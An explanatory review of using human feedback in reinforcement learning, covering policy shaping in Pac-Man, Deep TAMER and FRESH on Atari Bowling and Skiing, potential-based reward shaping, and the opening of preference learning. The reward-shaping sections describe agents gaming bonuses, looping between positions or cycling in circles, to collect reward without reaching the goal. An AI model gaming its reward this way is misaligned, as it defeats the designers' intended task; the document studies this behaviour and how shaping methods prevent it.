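# Human feedback as prior knowledge in reinforcement learning: performance gains, superhuman results and trust

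## How human feedback acts as prior knowledge

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, known as an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have applied RL to board games, video games, robots and language models. In its basic form, the agent starts with no knowledge of the task, but the people training it usually have plenty and can pass some of it on through feedback. They rate what the agent has done, compare two of its attempts, perform the task themselves, or take over when the agent goes wrong. ChatGPT is the best-known product of such training. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's developers trained a reward model to predict how people would score a piece of text, then used those predictions as the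 reward.

A small version of the arcade game Pac-Man shows the parts of an RL problem. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues trained an agent on a five-by-five board with two food pellets and one ghost. The *state* is everything the agent takes into account when it moves: the positions of Pac-Man and the ghost, the direction the ghost faces, and which pellets remain. The *actions* are the four directions. The *environment reward*, the reward built into the game, is 10 points for a pellet, 500 for clearing the board, minus 500 for meeting the ghost, and minus 1 for every step. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, usually a probability for each action. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

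Many agents compare actions by estimating an *action value*, Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Later rewards usually count for a little less. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Griffith and colleagues used, a 500-point win ten steps away is worth about 452 points now. Q-learning, a standard algorithm described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020), keeps a table of these values. After each move, it shifts one entry towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

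A reinforcement learning agent learns slowly by trial and error. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) observed that a Pac-Man agent that moves at random almost always dies, so it seldom earns the 500 points it needs to learn the goal of the game. The problem is worse in larger tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) propose human feedback as a remedy and describe it as a way of incorporating prior knowledge of the environment. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) use the same phrase for what experts draw on when they guide an agent through a large set of states, or away from a mediocre strategy that no small change would improve.

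### Four forms of feedback

A *rating*, or evaluative feedback, is a person's judgment of what the agent has just done, given as good, bad, or a number on a scale. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out that the trainer has to judge the task accurately but need not be an expert at performing it. For example, someone who plays Pac-Man badly can still see that walking into the ghost was a mistake.

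A *preference* is a judgement that one of two behaviours or texts is better. The person giving it doesn't have to choose a number, and it works even where nobody can write down a reward. Such comparisons now dominate the training of language models, so much that many people, as Metz and colleagues remark, treat "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) as another name for learning from preferences.

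A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task. Najar and Chetouani mainly distinguish demonstrations from advice, which they define as anything a teacher can communicate without doing the task, and they leave demonstrations out of their survey. A demonstration requires a teacher who has the skill to do the task, but it can carry more information than a right-or-wrong label. Such a label holds at most one bit, while a demonstrated choice among four directions can hold two.

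In an *intervention*, a person takes control during training to correct the agent. This resembles what Najar and Chetouani call corrective feedback, which indicates both that the agent erred and what it should have done. Because the person chooses when to step in, the corrections cluster around situations where the agent actually makes mistakes, which a demonstration recorded in advance may never include.

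### Where feedback enters the training process

The most systematic case for treating human feedback as prior knowledge comes from *Informed Machine Learning*, a 2019 survey by von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues at the Fraunhofer institutes in Germany. They define informed machine learning as learning from both data and prior knowledge, where the knowledge exists beforehand, is separate from the data, and is explicitly built into the training process. Reasons cited in the survey for using this approach include scarce data, the need to respect physical laws or safety rules, and the need for models that people can interpret.

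Their taxonomy sorts methods by where the knowledge comes from, how it is represented, and where it enters the learning process. They found eight representations in the literature: algebraic equations, logic rules, simulation results, differential equations, knowledge graphs (networks of facts about how things relate), probabilistic relations, invariances (such as the fact that a rotated cat is still a cat), and human feedback. Human feedback is less formal than the other seven, which makes it harder to express mathematically. For example, physicists know that water density in a lake cannot fall with depth, so a model that predicts the lake's temperature can be penalized for any prediction that breaks that inequality. The word "good", typed by someone watching Pac-Man, has no such ready translation, and much of the research on learning from feedback consists of competing ways to give it a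 mathematical meaning.

Von Rueden and colleagues distinguish four points of entry:

- the *training data*;
- the *hypothesis set*, meaning the range of models that training could produce, which depends on choices such as the architecture of a neural network;
- the *learning algorithm*, which turns data into changes to the model;
- the *final hypothesis*, the finished model, which people can check against what they already know.

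The survey places ratings in the learning algorithm, citing TAMER, in which the agent learns to predict its trainer's ratings and picks the action with the highest prediction, and its neural-network successor, Deep TAMER. It places learning from preferences there too. It puts demonstrations under both training data and the hypothesis set, citing a method that trains a network on expert play before the agent starts practising. The hypothesis set is a loose fit, since this early training gives the network better starting weights but doesn't change the range of policies it can represent. The survey has no example of a person taking over from an RL agent. Such an intervention records the right action in a given state, much as a demonstration does, so it seems to belong under training data.

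The label "learning algorithm" therefore covers both methods that replace the task reward with human feedback and methods that only supplement it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER and Deep TAMER as reward replacement, because the agent maximises predicted human approval instead of any task reward. It classes policy shaping as guidance that acts on the policy. The difference matters when the trainer is wrong, because the game's own score can eventually correct for bad ratings that supplement it, but an agent trained on ratings alone has no independent standard by which to discover the error.

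People also shape an agent before anyone gives feedback. Retzlaff and colleagues argue that RL is a human-in-the-loop method from the start, because specialists define the problem and construct the states, actions and reward function. Von Rueden and colleagues use a narrower notion of prior knowledge, which excludes knowledge that designers routinely build into a system, such as the choice of input features, because nobody can separate it from the design.

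### Is it really "prior"?

Their definition is hard to reconcile with their own eighth category. It requires prior knowledge to exist before training, but a rating of a move does not exist until the agent has made the move. Najar and Chetouani's survey clarifies the problem by distinguishing general advice from contextual advice. People can give the agent general advice, such as an if-then rule or a step-by-step plan, before learning begins, so it fits the definition. Ratings and corrections are contextual because they are meaningful only in relation to a particular moment of the task.

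Feedback given during training can count as prior knowledge because the trainer's understanding comes first and the ratings express it. A person training a Pac-Man agent already knows that ghosts kill and pellets score, and did not learn this from the agent's games. Cederborg and colleagues had volunteers judge recorded games and collected every judgement before any agent began to learn, so their feedback strictly met the definition of prior knowledge. The same judgements delivered live would have carried much the same knowledge.

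A trainer's knowledge of the task is prior knowledge, but the trainer's ratings are only partly so. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route, and the researchers compared the ratings of its first step. Workers who had watched a bad dog gave that step an average of +9.8, while those who had watched a passable dog gave it −18.3 and those who had watched a good one −10.8. Everyone knew the same goal and saw the same step, but people were grading improvement. A rating thus mixes what the trainer knew beforehand with what the trainer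 has just seen the learner do, and an algorithm that treats it as a permanent fact about the action will sometimes learn the wrong thing.

In standard active learning, an algorithm picks out data points and asks a person to label them. Von Rueden and colleagues do not count this as informed learning, because the person's knowledge serves only to generate labels. This raises a further difficulty for treating preferences as prior knowledge, since a preference between two clips of behaviour also answers a query, and a reward model learns from it exactly as it would from a label. The RL agent as a whole could still qualify, because it learns from both its own observations and human knowledge, but the reward model has only the labels to learn from. Whether preferences count as prior knowledge therefore depends on whether one classifies the whole agent or the reward model alone, and the taxonomy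 does not settle that.

Human feedback is prior knowledge in the loose sense that people know things the agent doesn't, and their feedback transfers that knowledge. This sense is more useful here than the stricter one from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is the probability assigned before seeing some piece of evidence. One method does use feedback in this probabilistic way.

### Policy shaping: feedback as a probability

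Reward shaping, the older way to use a trainer's "right" or "wrong", converts the label into a number and adds it to the environment reward. The number is hard to choose. Griffith and colleagues tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and kept the value that worked best in each game, which was 100 in Pac-Man but 1 in Frogger, where larger values could trap the agent in endless loops.

Their alternative, policy shaping, treats the label as evidence about which action is best. The algorithm, Advise, needs one number about the trainer: C, the probability that a given label is correct. Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones, and that before any labels it was as likely to be good as bad. If the action is good, the chance of those labels is C^r (1−C)^w. If it is bad, the chance is (1−C)^r C^w. Dividing both by the factors they share leaves only the difference D = r − w, and Bayes'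 rule gives

P(good) = C^D / (C^D + (1−C)^D).

For a trainer who is right 80% of the time and an action with three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, this is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520, or about 0.985. Other values of C give these probabilities that the action is good:

| C | One net "wrong" | One net "right" | Three net "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
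| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.985 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9999 |

Only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels matters, so ten "right" and seven "wrong" count the same as three "right" and none "wrong". This follows from assuming that the labels are independent. Cederborg and colleagues concede that this assumption is an approximation, since a teacher who misjudges a situation once will probably misjudge it again.

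The agent also has its own probability for each action, based on the rewards it has collected. Advise multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales the products so that they sum to one. Suppose the agent gives "up" a probability of 0.10 and the other three directions 0.30 each, and the trainer has given "up" three net "right" labels and the others none. With the formula above, which Cederborg and colleagues used, "up" gets 0.10 × 0.985 and each of the others 0.30 × 0.5. After rescaling, "up" has risen only to 0.18, because a direction with no labels still gets a probability of 0.5 from the feedback.

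Griffith and colleagues used a stronger version, which assumes that the trainer has exactly one best action in mind for each state, so praise for "up" also counts against every other action. Each net "right" label then multiplies an action's weight by C/(1−C), which is 4 when C is 0.8. Three labels multiply it by 64, and the probability of "up" rises from 0.10 to 0.88. Whether the same three labels shift the agent's choice slightly or almost determine it depends on what the trainer is assumed to have meant.

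A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work, objected that counting labels already turns them into values, which the method was supposed to avoid. The count is a number, but it is not added to the total that the agent tries to maximise, so the agent cannot raise its score by collecting praise.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a synthetic oracle, a program that stands in for the human trainer, and averaged the results of 500 runs of 300 games each. They scored each method by its gain over an agent without feedback, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward. With a correct label after every move, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, against 0.58 for the best rival, and 0.45 against 0.16 in Frogger. When half the moves were labelled and 80% of the labels were correct, Advise still led in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but fell behind in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25). The set-up favoured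 Advise's central assumption, because where a state had several equally good actions, the experimenters docked 10 points from all but one.

Human volunteers taught an agent better than a program did. Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7 and gave the algorithm feedback from 26 volunteers. Over 1,000 games on one board, the agent averaged 426 points with no teacher, 444 with a synthetic oracle and 462 with the volunteers. On a second board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The oracle approved one way to win and rejected every other, while the volunteers approved of any sensible play. The benefit of their feedback was faster learning, since Q-learning eventually finds the best policy on these boards without help.

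Advise depends on an estimate of C, the probability that a feedback label is correct, which nobody knows exactly for a human trainer. Griffith and colleagues tested incorrect estimates by setting the true value to 0.8 and supplying labels after half the moves. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned hardly faster than it would have without feedback. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but they warned against relying on this because an overestimate can leave the agent with an inferior policy, especially when feedback is rare.

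An example with two moves, only one of which can be best, shows why. The agent gives the better move a probability of 0.6, but the trainer mistakenly labels it "wrong" and gives no further labels. If C is correctly set at 0.8, the probability falls to 0.27, and the agent will still try the move often enough to learn its value. If C is set at 0.99, the probability falls to 0.015, and the agent will almost never try the move and discover the trainer's error. Frequent labels would soon outweigh the mistake, which is probably why overconfidence did no harm in the two games.

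Guessing a single value of C is even riskier with several trainers. Yamagata and colleagues simulated eight trainers with accuracies from 0.2 to 0.9 and found that estimating each trainer's C during learning beat fixing it at 0.8 for everyone. In runs with a single trainer, fixing C at the wrong value severely damaged performance. A trainer who is right only 20% of the time teaches the agent to do the wrong thing if the algorithm treats them as reliable. As the first row of the table shows, inverting that trainer's labels makes them as informative as those of a trainer who is right 80% of the time.

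*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes a method that also estimates each trainer's reliability. To reduce the large amount of feedback that Advise needs, the method requests labels only for the actions the agent is least certain about. Agents learned faster in most of the tasks, again with simulated trainers. The paper treats the agent's own policy as the prior and the human feedback as the evidence that updates it, which reverses the usual description. The method multiplies the two together, so the result is the same whichever is called the prior.

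## Training an Atari Bowling agent with people's ratings

The Pac-Man board in the policy shaping experiments was small enough for the algorithm to keep a separate count of labels for every state. An agent that sees a video game through the images on the screen can't do this. Two grayscale images of 160 by 160 pixels contain 51,200 numbers, and many of the images the agent sees will be new to it. A rating helps only if the agent can apply it to similar images, which neural networks are good at.

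Two teams tried such networks on the Atari 2600 game Bowling. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, trained an agent on people's ratings alone, without the game's score. Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *FRESH*, converted people's labels into a bonus and added it to the score.

The agent has four actions in Bowling: do nothing, move up, move down and bowl. It moves the bowler into position, releases the ball, and can then curve the ball once as it rolls. A game has ten rounds of up to two balls each. Scoring follows ordinary ten-pin bowling, except that the last round never earns extra balls, so the highest possible score is 270.

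Agents that learn from the score alone have struggled with this simple game. Xiao and colleagues point out that when one ball knocks down all ten pins, the game doesn't award the points until the end of the next turn, so the agent has to learn that they came from a throw it made a turn earlier. Warnell and colleagues cite agents that trained for days and reached only 35 to 70 points. A person watching the game can tell that the throw was good as soon as the pins fall.

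### Deep TAMER: predicting the trainer's rating

Deep TAMER extends TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009. Both systems learn to predict a trainer's numerical ratings. TAMER used a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. This can work when a designer supplies a few meaningful inputs, such as the position of the ball, but the brightness of a single pixel means little by itself, so Deep TAMER uses a neural network.

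Warnell and colleagues assume that the trainer has some rule in mind, H(s, a), that assigns a rating to every action a in every state s. The network's estimate of this rule is Ĥ(s, a). When the trainer gives a rating h, the network's loss for a recent state and action is

loss = w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]².

The algorithm then adjusts the network slightly to reduce this loss. The weight w is the estimated probability that the trainer meant the rating for that action.

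The weight accounts for the delay in people's reactions. Warnell and colleagues assume that the delay is equally likely to be anything between 0.2 and 4 seconds, so actions outside that window get a weight of zero. The game ran at about 20 steps per second, so each step inside the window lasts about 0.05 seconds and gets a weight of 0.05/3.8, or about 0.013. A single "good" counts equally towards about 76 steps, most of which had nothing to do with the trainer's rating. The network can still learn over time which steps matter, because good ratings keep following well-aimed throws, while idle steps come before both good and bad ratings.

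The shape of the window affected the agents' performance. In a small comparison with eight trainers, agents did worse when Warnell and colleagues used a delay curve from the earlier TAMER work, which peaks at 0.28 seconds and puts less than 1% of its weight on delays of more than two seconds. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the throw or spin that decided the result, so the curve gave that action almost no credit.

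Fifteen minutes of ratings is too little to teach a network to read pictures from scratch. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained the network that reads the screen, the *encoder*, before collecting any ratings. They gathered screens from random play and used them to train an autoencoder, in which the encoder compresses two screens from 51,200 numbers to 100 and a second network tries to rebuild the screens from those 100. This step needs no ratings because the rebuilt screens can be compared with the originals. They then froze the encoder's 76,035 weights and used the ratings to train only a small network on top of it, with two layers of 16 units, one output per action and roughly 2,000 weights in total.

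Deep TAMER also reuses each rating many times, whereas the original TAMER learned from each step only once. A *feedback replay buffer* stores every rating along with the steps in its window. The network learns from each new rating immediately, and every ten steps it learns again from a random sample of stored ones. Trainers gave a rating about every 25 steps, so the network made about 2.5 updates from stored ratings for each update from a new one.

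The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted rating and, unlike Q-learning, ignores later rewards. This can work because the trainer's ratings already take an action's later effects into account. For example, a person approves of a throw because of the pins it knocked down.

### Nine trainers and fifteen minutes

Each of the nine trainers in the main experiment first played two games of Bowling. They practised giving feedback for ten minutes, then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, typically giving about 1,000 ratings. The agents' average score passed the trainers' own average after 7 minutes. After 15 minutes it passed the score of a professional games tester, whose results in a 2015 study have since served as a human standard in Atari research. Six of the nine agents ended with a higher score than their own trainer.

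Nine trainers who used the original TAMER on the same images failed to produce a useful agent. Two standard deep RL algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, also learned nothing useful in 15 minutes. Warnell and colleagues note that such algorithms still play Bowling badly after 50 to 100 million steps, whereas 15 minutes of Deep TAMER is about 18,000 steps, not counting the random play used to train the encoder. The Deep TAMER agents also beat the published score of a method that learns from human demonstrations. Warnell and colleagues attribute this to Bowling being harder to play than to judge.

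The comparison between agents and their own trainers is the weakest part of the result. Each trainer played only two games, too few to measure skill well, and played them before watching an agent bowl. If agents and trainers were evenly matched, six or more of the nine agents would still outscore their trainers about a quarter of the time. The average score across all nine agents is better evidence. Xiao and colleagues report an average of about 180 points, compared with about 150 for the professional tester.

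Warnell and colleagues tested the method only on Bowling because collecting human feedback is slow, and for the same reason they set most of the system's parameters by intuition. Bowling suits the method unusually well because the agent makes only a few decisions per throw and the trainer sees the result within seconds. In a game where a mistake's effect appears a minute later, the action responsible would fall far outside the four-second window, and the rating would apply to whatever the agent was doing at the time. A trainer could avoid this by foreseeing the consequences and rating the mistake as it happened, but that takes more skill than judging a throw by the number of pins it knocks down.

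### FRESH: labels as a bonus on the score

FRESH, short for "Feedback-based REward SHaping", collects feedback from recordings instead of live play. A person watches a recorded stretch of the game, slowed down if necessary, and marks actions as good or bad. They can also mark the state itself, answer "not sure", or skip the rest of the recording. Each label belongs to a particular frame, so FRESH doesn't have to infer which action the person meant.

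A neural network learns to predict the labels. Like the stronger version of policy shaping, the method assumes that every state has exactly one best action. A "good" label raises the predicted probability that the labeled action is best, and a "bad" label raises the combined probability of the other actions. When the labels are for states instead of actions, the network predicts the probability that a person would call a state good.

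A network makes a prediction for any picture, even one unlike anything a person has labelled, and a wrong prediction would mislead the agent. FRESH therefore uses an *ensemble*, a group of predictors whose disagreement indicates that a prediction may be unreliable. Ten output branches, or heads, predict the best action, and ten more predict whether the state is good. The heads share the layers that process the picture, but each starts with different random weights and learns from a different random sample of the labels. They should mostly agree on pictures similar to the labelled ones.

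FRESH measures confidence as 1 minus the standard deviation of the heads' predictions, and ignores a prediction whose confidence is too low. The reward that the agent learns from is

reward = game's reward + 0.2 × action bonus + 0.1 × state bonus.

The action bonus is 1 if the agent takes the action the network predicts to be best and the confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise it is 0. The state bonus is 1 if the agent reaches a state the network confidently predicts to be good. The best-performing thresholds kept about 97% of the action predictions and 85% of the state predictions.

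The published formula for confidence in actions depends on how the actions are numbered, although the numbering is arbitrary. It uses the standard deviation of the action numbers that the heads choose. If five heads choose action 1 and five choose action 2, the standard deviation is 0.53 and the confidence is 0.47, which is above the threshold of zero that Xiao and colleagues used. If five choose action 1 and five choose action 4, the standard deviation is 1.58, the confidence is −0.58, and the agent gets no bonus, even though the heads are just as evenly divided. Counting how many heads agree would avoid the problem.

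For Bowling, Xiao and colleagues began with 500 labels on recordings of random play and collected more every 30 games as the agent learned. People marked about five actions or states as bad for every one they marked as good. The agent was a DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network in place of a table. It averaged 187 points, which they report as 21.4% above the human expert, and its best score was over 200. For comparison, they give 70.5 for a Double DQN without human feedback. The expert is the same professional tester that Warnell and colleagues used.

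The other game was Skiing, in which the player races downhill through gates. The score is a time with a minus sign, so scores closer to zero are better. The penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the run, which makes it hard for an agent to learn which turn was the mistake. FRESH began with 5,000 labels, ten times as many as in Bowling, and averaged −4,400, equal to the expert's score.

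Xiao and colleagues do not report how many people gave the labels. They refer throughout to "a human operator", and they average their results over five runs "with different human feedback and initialization". This could mean five people, or one person who labelled five sets of recordings. If one careful labeller, perhaps one of the researchers, produced every result, the findings may not hold for people in general. Xiao and colleagues also did not measure how well the labellers played, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the agents played better than the people who trained them.

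Xiao and colleagues also tested which parts of FRESH its Bowling results depended on. Labels on actions alone worked nearly as well as labels on both actions and states, but an agent with labels on states alone never scored well. With one head instead of ten, the average score fell below the expert's and results varied more from run to run. Twenty heads were also worse than ten. These tests reused labels from the main experiment, so they don't show how the results would vary with new labellers.

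In Bowling, the game's score seems to have added little to what agents learned from the labels. Deep TAMER reached about 180 from ratings alone, and FRESH, which also used the score, reached 187. The score clearly helped in Skiing, where FRESH did better than a policy that only followed the label network's predictions.

The similar Bowling scores are a little surprising because, according to Najar and Chetouani, Knox and Stone had earlier found that feedback works better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it alters the agent's estimates of long-term value. Deep TAMER's ratings determine the action directly, while FRESH's labels affect it only through the agent's value estimates. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to test this rule, but FRESH does show that adding a bonus to the reward can work well.

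### How a bonus can trap the agent

A bonus for good behaviour can change which behaviour is best. The lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example in which four positions in a row lead to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for every step between positions and earns 100 for the final step into the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each forward step between positions, so a step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1. Walking straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 points. But a step forward followed by a step back earns 1 point and leaves the agent where it started. If later points count as much as earlier ones, the agent does best by going back and forth forever.

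In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that cannot do this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can express how promising the state looks. For a move from state s to state s′, the bonus is

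F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains points when it moves to a more promising state and loses them again when it moves back. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions add 3 points for a step forward and subtract 3 for a step back. With the cost of 1 point per step, a round trip earns 2 − 4 = −2 points, exactly what it earned before the designer added any bonus.

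The proof that such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged is short. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its total discounted bonus is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel, and every later potential cancels in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that the potential is zero where the game ends or, in an endless task, that discounting shrinks the last term to zero. The agent cannot change its starting state, s₀, so the bonus shifts every policy's total by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

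Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form can make an inferior policy look best in some tasks. A designer needs to know more about how the task works to rule this out.

FRESH's bonus does not have the required potential-based form, in which the bonus depends only on the state the agent leaves and the state it reaches. FRESH adds 0.2 for the action that the network predicts and nothing for any other, even when another action would lead to the same next screen. For example, once the agent has used its one chance to curve the ball, moving up and moving down should have the same effect. The state bonus also lacks the required form because there is no penalty for leaving a good state, so an agent could leave and return repeatedly and collect 0.1 each time.

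These amounts are larger than they look because Xiao and colleagues clip the game's reward, a common step in Atari research that caps it at 1 each time the agent scores. Five approved actions therefore earn as much as a strike. Clipping also gives the agent the same reward for a strike as for a single fallen pin. This may be part of the reason that labels helped so much in Bowling, since a person can tell a strike from a poor throw.

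Xiao and colleagues warn that early in training, before the network has seen a varied set of labels, the agent can be distracted from its true goal and start to cycle. They added a penalty that cancels the bonus whenever the screen barely changes from one step to the next. This deters the agent from standing still, but not from following a longer loop in which the picture keeps changing. They suggest a potential-based version as future work.

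In FRESH, the game's own score can outweigh mistaken labels, but this is not guaranteed however long the agent trains, because the bonus from human feedback keeps its full weight throughout. Xiao and colleagues found that constant weights worked well, so they didn't reduce them. The high scores suggest that mistaken labels did not leave the agent badly stuck in these two games.

Converting a person's labels into potentials is hard because people tend to judge actions, while a potential describes states. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) tried to automate the conversion in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. They placed an agent in the top left corner of a 20-by-20 grid, with the goal at the bottom right, and gave it a bonus for moving right or down. With the plain bonus, the agent got worse over time because it found a loop that kept earning the bonus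 and stopped heading for the goal. Their method learns a potential from the bonus while the agent trains. An agent trained this way reached the goal sooner than one without advice.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in the proof behind this method. When a potential depends on the action and changes during training, the cancellation leaves the potential's current value. Harutyunyan and colleagues had assumed that it leaves the starting value, which they set to zero. The remaining value can differ between actions, so bad advice can still change which policy the agent learns. After Behboudian and colleagues corrected the error, good advice no longer sped up learning. They proposed a simpler method that leaves the reward unchanged and instead biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice, gradually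 reducing this bias to zero during training. In their experiments, good advice sped up learning, and bad advice did not stop the agent from finding the best policy.

FRESH retrains its label network after every 300 new labels, so its bonus for the same action can change between weeks of labelling or within a single session. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* lists the relationship between the speed of these changes and the stability of the agent's learning as an unresolved problem.

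### Scores without human feedback

Both teams chose games that agents without human help played badly until 2020. That year, *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep RL agent to beat the standard human score in all 57 games of the Atari benchmark, though researchers dispute how demanding that standard is. Weeks later, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reported scores above the human average in the games that had remained unsolved, including Bowling and Skiing.

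| Agent | Human feedback | Bowling | Skiing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | – | 160 | −4,336 | Ecoffet and colleagues |
| Deep TAMER | Ratings only | about 180 | not tested | Xiao and colleagues |
| FRESH | Labels and game score | 187 | −4,400 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Agent57 | None | 251 | −4,203 | Badia and colleagues |
| Go-Explore | None | 260 | −3,660 | Ecoffet and colleagues |

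Agent57 trains policies that range from highly exploratory to purely score-seeking. The exploratory ones receive an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. This reward is not potential-based either, but Agent57 estimates it separately from the game's score and can play with a policy that gives it almost no weight. The policies also differ in their discount factors, which go up to 0.9999. High discount factors help in Skiing, where the reward arrives only at the end. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps less than 0.01% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 90% at 0.9999. Even so, Agent57 beat the human score in Skiing by only 134 points, while its own results had a spread of about 608.

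Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues built, keeps an archive of the game states it has reached. It repeatedly returns to a promising state by restoring a saved copy of the game, then explores from there with random actions. It then trains a policy on the best sequences it has found, so the agent learns from demonstrations that come from its own search rather than from a person. Ecoffet and colleagues object that Agent57 played an easier, mostly deterministic version of the games, whereas their final policies had to cope with random disturbances.

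These scores show that agents can play both games well without human feedback, and that the agents trained with it scored far below what is possible in Bowling. The advantage of human feedback was that agents learned faster. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Agent57 scored only 34 in Bowling after a billion frames and needed 90 billion to reach 240. At the console's 60 frames per second, 90 billion frames is about 48 years of continuous play. MEME, the successor introduced in the paper, reached 262 after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play.

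Agents with less training still struggle in Bowling and Skiing. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five agents after 10 million frames, nearly two days of play. In Bowling, DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and practises inside it, scored 101, while the other four scored between 29 and 59. In Skiing, the four reported scores ranged from about −19,600 to −30,000.

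## Combining preferences and demonstrations in nine Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better, because they found that people compare more consistently than they score. A person can rate a throw in Bowling by the number of pins that fall, but it is much harder to put a number on one second of a simulated robot's hopping. The agent never received the environment reward. In the Atari games, the researchers also blacked out the on-screen score to keep it out of the networks' input.

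The agent learns by ordinary RL, but its reward comes from a reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to each step. While the agent trains, a program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. A person chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". The reward model keeps training on the answers as they accumulate. As the agent improves, the clips show new situations, and the person's answers train the reward model to cover them.

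### From comparisons to a reward

To turn "this clip is better" into numbers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total predicted reward of all the steps in each clip. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Suppose the totals are 3 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. Then P is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 0.88. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the model's probability for the clip the person chose. It is 0.13 if the person chose clip 1 and 2.13 if they chose clip 2. In the second case, training raises the predicted rewards in clip 2 and lowers those in clip 1. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

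Only the difference between the totals matters, as with the Elo ratings of two chess players. Totals of 103 and 101 also give 0.88, so comparisons can't determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the model's output to a fixed mean and spread before the agent learned from it.

People also make mistakes, and the plain formula handles them badly. If the totals differ by 10, it gives the worse clip a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of being chosen, so a single mistaken answer produces a loss of 10 and can distort the model. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability to 0.9P + 0.05. Every choice then has a probability of at least 5%, and the loss from a single answer can't exceed about 3.

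"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Most of the labels came from contractors, who read a short description of the task and took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. As a baseline, a synthetic oracle always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

In the robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match agents trained on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later, which makes learning easier. In the published version of the paper, they add that the scale of the rewards or a setting that encourages exploration might also explain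 the difference.

Human labels clearly beat synthetic ones in Ant, one of the robot tasks, which uses a four-legged robot. Contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this turned out to be a useful hint. The prior knowledge therefore came at least as much from whoever wrote the instructions as from the contractors.

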